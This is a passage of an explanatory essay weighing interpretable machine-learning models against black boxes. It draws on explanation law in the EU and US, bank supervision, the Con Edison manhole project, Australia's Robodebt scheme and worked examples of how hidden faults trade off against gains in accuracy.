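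The EU's Court of Justice set one limit in February 2025, in a case against the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula is not enough, but an account of how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. A company can therefore keep its black box if it can accurately describe how the model used a person's data. This is hard because of the weaknesses of post-hoc methods, and would be much easier with an interpretable model.

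The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for high-risk uses, including credit scoring and hiring. Developers must make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. They must also design it so that people can oversee it, disregard its output and stop it. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as passed, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the transparency and oversight duties, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

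In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Zhong and colleagues quote Rohit Chopra, who directed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2022, as saying that this right is "not diminished simply because a company uses a complex algorithm". They conclude that explanations must be completely faithful to the model. The official commentary on the rules requires less. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender scored, but the lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. A short list of factors is therefore enough, and a post-hoc method can supply one if it identifies the right factors. Including a factor that played no part, as in the example of the 19-year-old, might not be acceptable.

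US criminal courts have required even less in at least one prominent case. Brookings cites *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, in which the court ruled that a risk score's lack of explainability did not violate due process.

Bank supervisors have relied mainly on controls. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US regulator asked banks to document their models, monitor the results and have independent experts challenge them. They didn't prescribe a type of model, although experts find it harder to challenge one they can't follow. In *Managing Explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues suggest that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses, the safeguards they discuss include restricting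 complex models to certain kinds of loan and setting a floor under the capital requirement. If the standard method required $100 million of capital and the floor were 70% of that, a bank using a black box would still have to hold at least $70 million.

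## Is the real choice between convenience now and control later?

Some supporters of interpretable models argue that an organisation that chooses one gives up convenience rather than accuracy. The argument has four steps.

1. A black box is quicker to build than an interpretable model of similar accuracy, and easier to sell.
2. Its costs come later, as faults that nobody can find, repairs that nobody can make and dependence on a supplier.
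3. Over the model's life, those costs exceed whatever the black box saved or gained at the start.
4. What looks like a price in accuracy is therefore a price in effort, which an organisation pays early to keep control.

Control here means the ability to find a fault, correct it, contest a decision and change supplier. A model can allow some of these and not others. For example, a county that uses COMPAS can stop buying it but can't look for faults in the formula or fix them.

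### The effort of building a readable model

Rudin agrees that black boxes are often easier to build, though she thinks interpretable models are worth the extra effort for serious decisions. When the data are clean and complete, an analyst can build a black box by running a standard program. To build an interpretable model, the analyst also has to work out with experts what they would find readable, and many organisations employ nobody trained to do this.

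Computing time is no longer always an obstacle to using an explainable model, since explainable boosting machines (EBMs) take about as long to tune as boosted trees. People now do most of the extra work that explainable models require. But black boxes have become more convenient too, because pretrained networks need no further training.

Crook and colleagues offer a way to count effort, performance and explainability together. They imagine a decision that some system, perhaps a person, already makes. At every moment the system has a cost proportional to

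1 / (a × performance + b × explainability),

where the weights a and b depend on the risks. Explainability might count for more in a court and performance for more in a hospital. Researchers choose a sequence of actions, such as building a model, improving it, explaining it and putting it to use. Their regret is the total cost over time minus the total cost of the best possible sequence. A team that spends two years on an excellent model therefore pays for two years of whatever people used in the meantime.

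This is a framework without data, and it treats explainability as valuable in itself. In the argument about control, explainability is valuable because it prevents later errors, so anyone who combines the two must avoid counting the same benefit twice.

Crook and colleagues also doubt that effort can always replace complexity. Researchers spent decades designing inputs by hand for images and language, but neural networks that learned their own features still did far better. The fourth step fails in such fields because no known amount of early effort produces an equally accurate interpretable model. The argument is plausible mainly for tabular data.

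### The New York power grid

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from a project with Con Edison, New York City's power company. In the late 1990s the company suspected that its old records could help predict failures, and in 2004 it began testing the idea with Columbia University. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, by Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, describes a network with more than 94,000 miles of high-voltage underground cable. At least 5% of Manhattan's low-voltage cables dated from before 1930.

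Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting "manhole events", which are fires, explosions and smoke usually caused by worn insulation on underground cables. The data included accounting records from the nineteenth century and trouble tickets, the shorthand notes that dispatchers typed when someone reported a problem. Rudin recalled in 2025 that boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%.

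The engineers could read the logistic regression, however, and tell the researchers where it looked wrong. Their comments led the team to correct the data and drop false assumptions about how the records had been created. The team then trained new models and showed them to the engineers again. According to Rudin, the project's most accurate models were small, readable ones that came out of this process.

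*Report cards for manholes*, by Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, describes a tool that produced a profile of each of the tens of thousands of Manhattan manholes that a model had ranked by risk. The profiles helped the team remove outliers and inputs that only seemed to predict trouble. Such an input might be a count of repairs that includes repairs made after a fire. It would look like an excellent predictor in old records but be useless for predicting the next fire.

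The team tested the ranking on a later period that it hadn't used for training. According to AIhub's *aaai2022 invited talk cynthia rudin on interpretable machine learning* (2022), Con Edison could have prevented up to 44% of that period's manhole events by acting on the riskiest 10% of the list. A random 10% of the list would have accounted for about 10% of events.

The 44% figure covers the whole project, including years of cleaning data, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of a readable model. No second team tried to correct the same data with a black box and post-hoc explanations, which is the comparison Crook and colleagues want. Readable inputs may also have mattered as much as a readable model. Rudin and colleagues stress that each input meant something to the engineers, and boosted trees with the same inputs might have prompted some of the same comments. Still, correcting the data mattered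 more in this project than the choice of algorithm, which made only a trivial difference.

### Technical debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for work that a team puts off by taking a shortcut and has to do later, often with more effort. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google applied the idea to machine learning. They observed that such systems can be quick to build and launch but difficult and expensive to maintain.

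One reason is that a model's inputs depend on one another, so changing one input changes how the model uses the rest. Another is that models keep using inputs that are no longer needed. In an example from Sculley and colleagues, a company replaces its old product numbers but leaves both sets in the model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails on the products for which it still relied on them. The researchers advise against accepting much more complexity for a tiny gain in accuracy.

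Their paper is good evidence that machine learning's maintenance problems appear late, but weaker evidence that black boxes cause more of them than interpretable models do. A logistic regression can depend on old product numbers as easily as a neural network can, and removing one of its inputs also changes the weights of the others. Someone who reads the regression is more likely to notice the old numbers, but a post-hoc list of important inputs might reveal them too. Sculley and colleagues also warn that technical debt has no exact measure, so a company can't calculate whether it outweighs a gain in accuracy.

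### Secrecy and dependence on suppliers

A company that sells predictions has a financial reason to keep its model secret. Rudin points out that courts pay for COMPAS, while it's hard to see how anyone could profit from an equally accurate list of three rules that anyone can copy. If a typing error in a long form adds years to a prisoner's sentence, the company bears none of the harm. She sees the same problem in the credit rating agencies whose judgements of mortgages contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

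Companies reply that people would manipulate a published model. Rudin answers that a model people can manipulate is probably badly designed. If the only way to improve a credit score is to become more likely to repay, publishing the model does no harm.

Rudin's example of a fault that outsiders couldn't trace comes from the 2018 California wildfires. Google was using BreezoMeter's air-quality model, which rated the air as good when other models showed that it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. People could check the rating against the US Environmental Protection Agency's free index, but Rudin writes that they will never learn why the model was so wrong. BreezoMeter may well have found and fixed the fault, so the case is evidence about models kept secret from outsiders, not about models too complex for even their owners to understand.

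British financial firms increasingly depend on models they don't own. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms about their AI systems for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that suppliers provided 53% of the systems that mattered most to the firms, up from 35% in 2024. Of the respondents, 77% said they had deep knowledge of the systems they had built, but only 24% said so of those they had bought. For bought systems, 81% relied on contracts and the supplier's assurances.

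These figures support the claim about dependence, but the dependence comes from who owns the model. A bank that trains its own boosted trees doesn't depend on a supplier, while a hospital that bought Epic's first sepsis model depended on Epic even though the model was a form of logistic regression. An organisation that wants control should therefore negotiate the right to inspect, test and replace a model, whatever its form.

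### What bank executives would accept

In June and July 2026, FT Longitude, the research arm of the *Financial Times*, surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries. The software companies SAS and Microsoft sponsored the survey, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). Gibson's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that 63% of the executives would be willing to use a black box if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable model.

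Only 18% of executives said that their banks' rules for governing AI were fully in operation, and only 19% said that their banks monitored models in real time for declining accuracy. 42% said that their banks had no "kill switch" for a model that crosses a preset limit. EconoTimes reported that, on average, a fifth of a bank's models operated outside its formal rules.

Gibson quotes Tyler Pichach of Microsoft as saying that the quick boost from a black box might appeal in the short term but would cause regulatory and risk problems. Noto (2026), in *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance*, quotes Anselmo Marmonti of SAS as saying that a model nobody can govern "may ultimately destroy more value than it creates". Both statements closely resemble the argument about convenience and control. But SAS sells risk management software and Microsoft sells AI services, so both companies benefit if banks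 worry about governance.

The 63% is also easy to misread because the executives answered a hypothetical question that left out the size of the improvement. Someone who would accept a black box for a 10% higher return might refuse one for 0.1%. The executives were also choosing performance, not convenience, so their answers don't show that banks adopt black boxes to save effort. The figures on controls are more informative, because a bank that can't detect a model's decline or switch it off will suffer longer from any fault, whether the model is a black box or readable.

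### How many hidden faults cancel a gain in accuracy?

Suppose an organisation makes 100,000 decisions a year, and a black box makes 500 fewer errors a year than the best interpretable model. If the black box develops a hidden fault that raises its error rate by three percentage points, staff may take four months longer to find and repair it than they would in an interpretable one. The organisation makes about 33,300 decisions in four months, so the delay causes about 1,000 extra errors, as many as the black box avoids in two years.

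In general, the number of faults per year at which the two models come out even is

g / (e × t),

where g is the black box's advantage in accuracy, e is the rise in the error rate during a fault, and t is the extra time in years before staff repair it. In the example this is 0.005 / (0.03 × ⅓), or 0.5 faults a year. The number of decisions doesn't matter, because it multiplies both the gain and the loss. The table keeps the three-point rise and varies the other two quantities.

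| Errors the black box avoids per year | One extra month | Four extra months | Twelve extra months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One fault every 2.5 years | One every 10 years | One every 30 years |
| 500 | One every 6 months | One every 2 years | One every 6 years |
| 2,000 | One every 6 weeks | One every 6 months | One every 18 months |

A single fault in ten years can cancel the benefit of avoiding 100 errors, but only frequent or long-lasting faults can cancel the benefit of avoiding 2,000.

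The extra time depends partly on how quickly the organisation learns whether its decisions were right. At a normal error rate of 10%, a month's 8,333 decisions would produce about 833 errors, give or take 27 (one standard deviation). The fault adds about 250 more, so anyone counting errors would notice, and staff would need extra time only to find the cause. A lender that must wait two years to learn whether borrowers default has no such early warning, so reading the model could save it far more time. Doctors who read the asthma rule recognised the danger in this way, before anyone used it on patients.

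The claim that later drawbacks outweigh early gains is the least supported step in the argument. The fault rate and the four months in this example are invented, and no study seems to have measured either for comparable black boxes and interpretable models. Researchers would have to follow pairs of models in use for several years and record each fault and its repair time. The individual cases are mixed. Engineers in New York found faults by reading a model, but the developers of the chest X-ray network discovered that it relied on the word "portable" even though it was a black box.

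### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that even a simple rule can do great harm. From 2016, the government automatically compared the annual income tax records showed for welfare recipients with the income they had reported every two weeks. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't prove their reports were right, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every two weeks.

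Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system divided her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no work. It then billed her for benefits she had been entitled to.

The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it before a court challenge ended the averaging in late 2019. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard evidence about people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

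People could find the fault without an explanation method. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and in 2017 a member of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't appeal against those rulings or stop the scheme. It also left recipients to disprove the debts, often with payslips from years earlier.

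Robodebt shows that readability doesn't guarantee control. People could find the fault, but those harmed by it couldn't make the government correct it, and contesting one debt didn't help the next person. Readability still helped, because the simple arithmetic let lawyers show exactly why the debts were wrong, which would have been harder with a neural network.

### Models that agree in testing and differ in use

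Models with the same test accuracy can behave differently in use, whether they are simple or complex. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Networks that read eye scans were about equally accurate in ordinary tests but differed more on scans from a type of camera not used in training. The researchers found similar differences among linear models that predict a trait from genes.

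They also use a basic model of an epidemic, which has only two settings: how many people an infected person infects per day, and how long that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a daily rate of

new infections per infected person − 1 / (days infectious).

In one version of the model, a person infects 0.4 others a day for 5 days. In another, a person infects 0.25 others a day for 20 days. Both give a growth rate of 0.2, with cases doubling every three and a half days, so they match the early data equally well. But the first predicts that at most 15% of the population will be infected at once, and the second predicts 48%.

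A forecaster who can read these models can see that they differ on how long people stay infectious, which doctors can measure. Reading them doesn't show which model is right, but with two black boxes the forecaster would know only that the predictions differed.

### Do interpretable models cope better with change?

The evidence is mixed on whether simple models hold up better under distribution shift. Many people expect them to because they can't learn so many accidental patterns. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand compared a linear rule with a more flexible tree on personal loans from the 1990s. The tree did better at first, but its lead faded as later customers came to differ from earlier ones.

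EBMs didn't show the same advantage on the reoffending data, where they lost about as much performance as boosted trees when researchers moved models between Kentucky and Broward County. *TableShift* (2023), by Josh Gardner and colleagues, covers 15 prediction tasks in which the test cases come from a different setting, such as another region. Models that were more accurate on familiar cases tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar ones, so a black box that is more accurate in the original setting will often remain so in a new one. But TableShift wasn't designed to compare interpretable models with black boxes.

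Readable inputs may matter more than a readable model. In 2019 Bret Nestor and colleagues tested models on intensive-care records from a hospital that had changed its record-keeping system in 2008. A random forest trained to predict deaths from the older records lost 0.29 in AUC on the newer ones. Grouping the raw entries into clinical concepts defined by experts, which kept their meaning when the system changed, reduced the loss to 0.06, even though the forest was still a black box.

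### When waiting costs more

Building an interpretable model may delay an improvement that people need now. Suppose the organisation with 100,000 decisions a year currently relies on staff who are wrong 14% of the time. A black box that is wrong 9.5% of the time will be ready in two months, and an interpretable model that is wrong 10% of the time will be ready in twelve. Waiting the extra ten months causes

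100,000 × 10/12 × (14% − 9.5%) = 3,750 errors.

If the black box would have one fault a year of the kind described above, choosing the interpretable model prevents 1,000 errors a year but adds 500 others. At that rate, it would take seven and a half years to make up for the delay. If faults occur only every two years, the interpretable model never makes up for it. Where each error is a missed cancer, an organisation would need strong evidence about hidden faults to justify waiting.

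A large and lasting gain in accuracy is even harder to outweigh. If the black box were five percentage points more accurate than the interpretable model, it would avoid 5,000 errors a year, and it would take five such faults every year to cancel that gain.

The organisation could use the black box from the second month, with monitoring and limits on the decisions it is used for, and replace it when the interpretable model is ready. In the example, this avoids the 3,750 errors and still provides a readable model after a year. Crook and colleagues' framework allows for such a sequence, since it is a way to judge a series of actions over time. But the organisation may put off the replacement. Many healthcare organisations kept Epic's original sepsis model for years after outsiders reported its poor performance. Before a team starts using a temporary black box, it should therefore set a date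 for removing it and fund the work on its successor.
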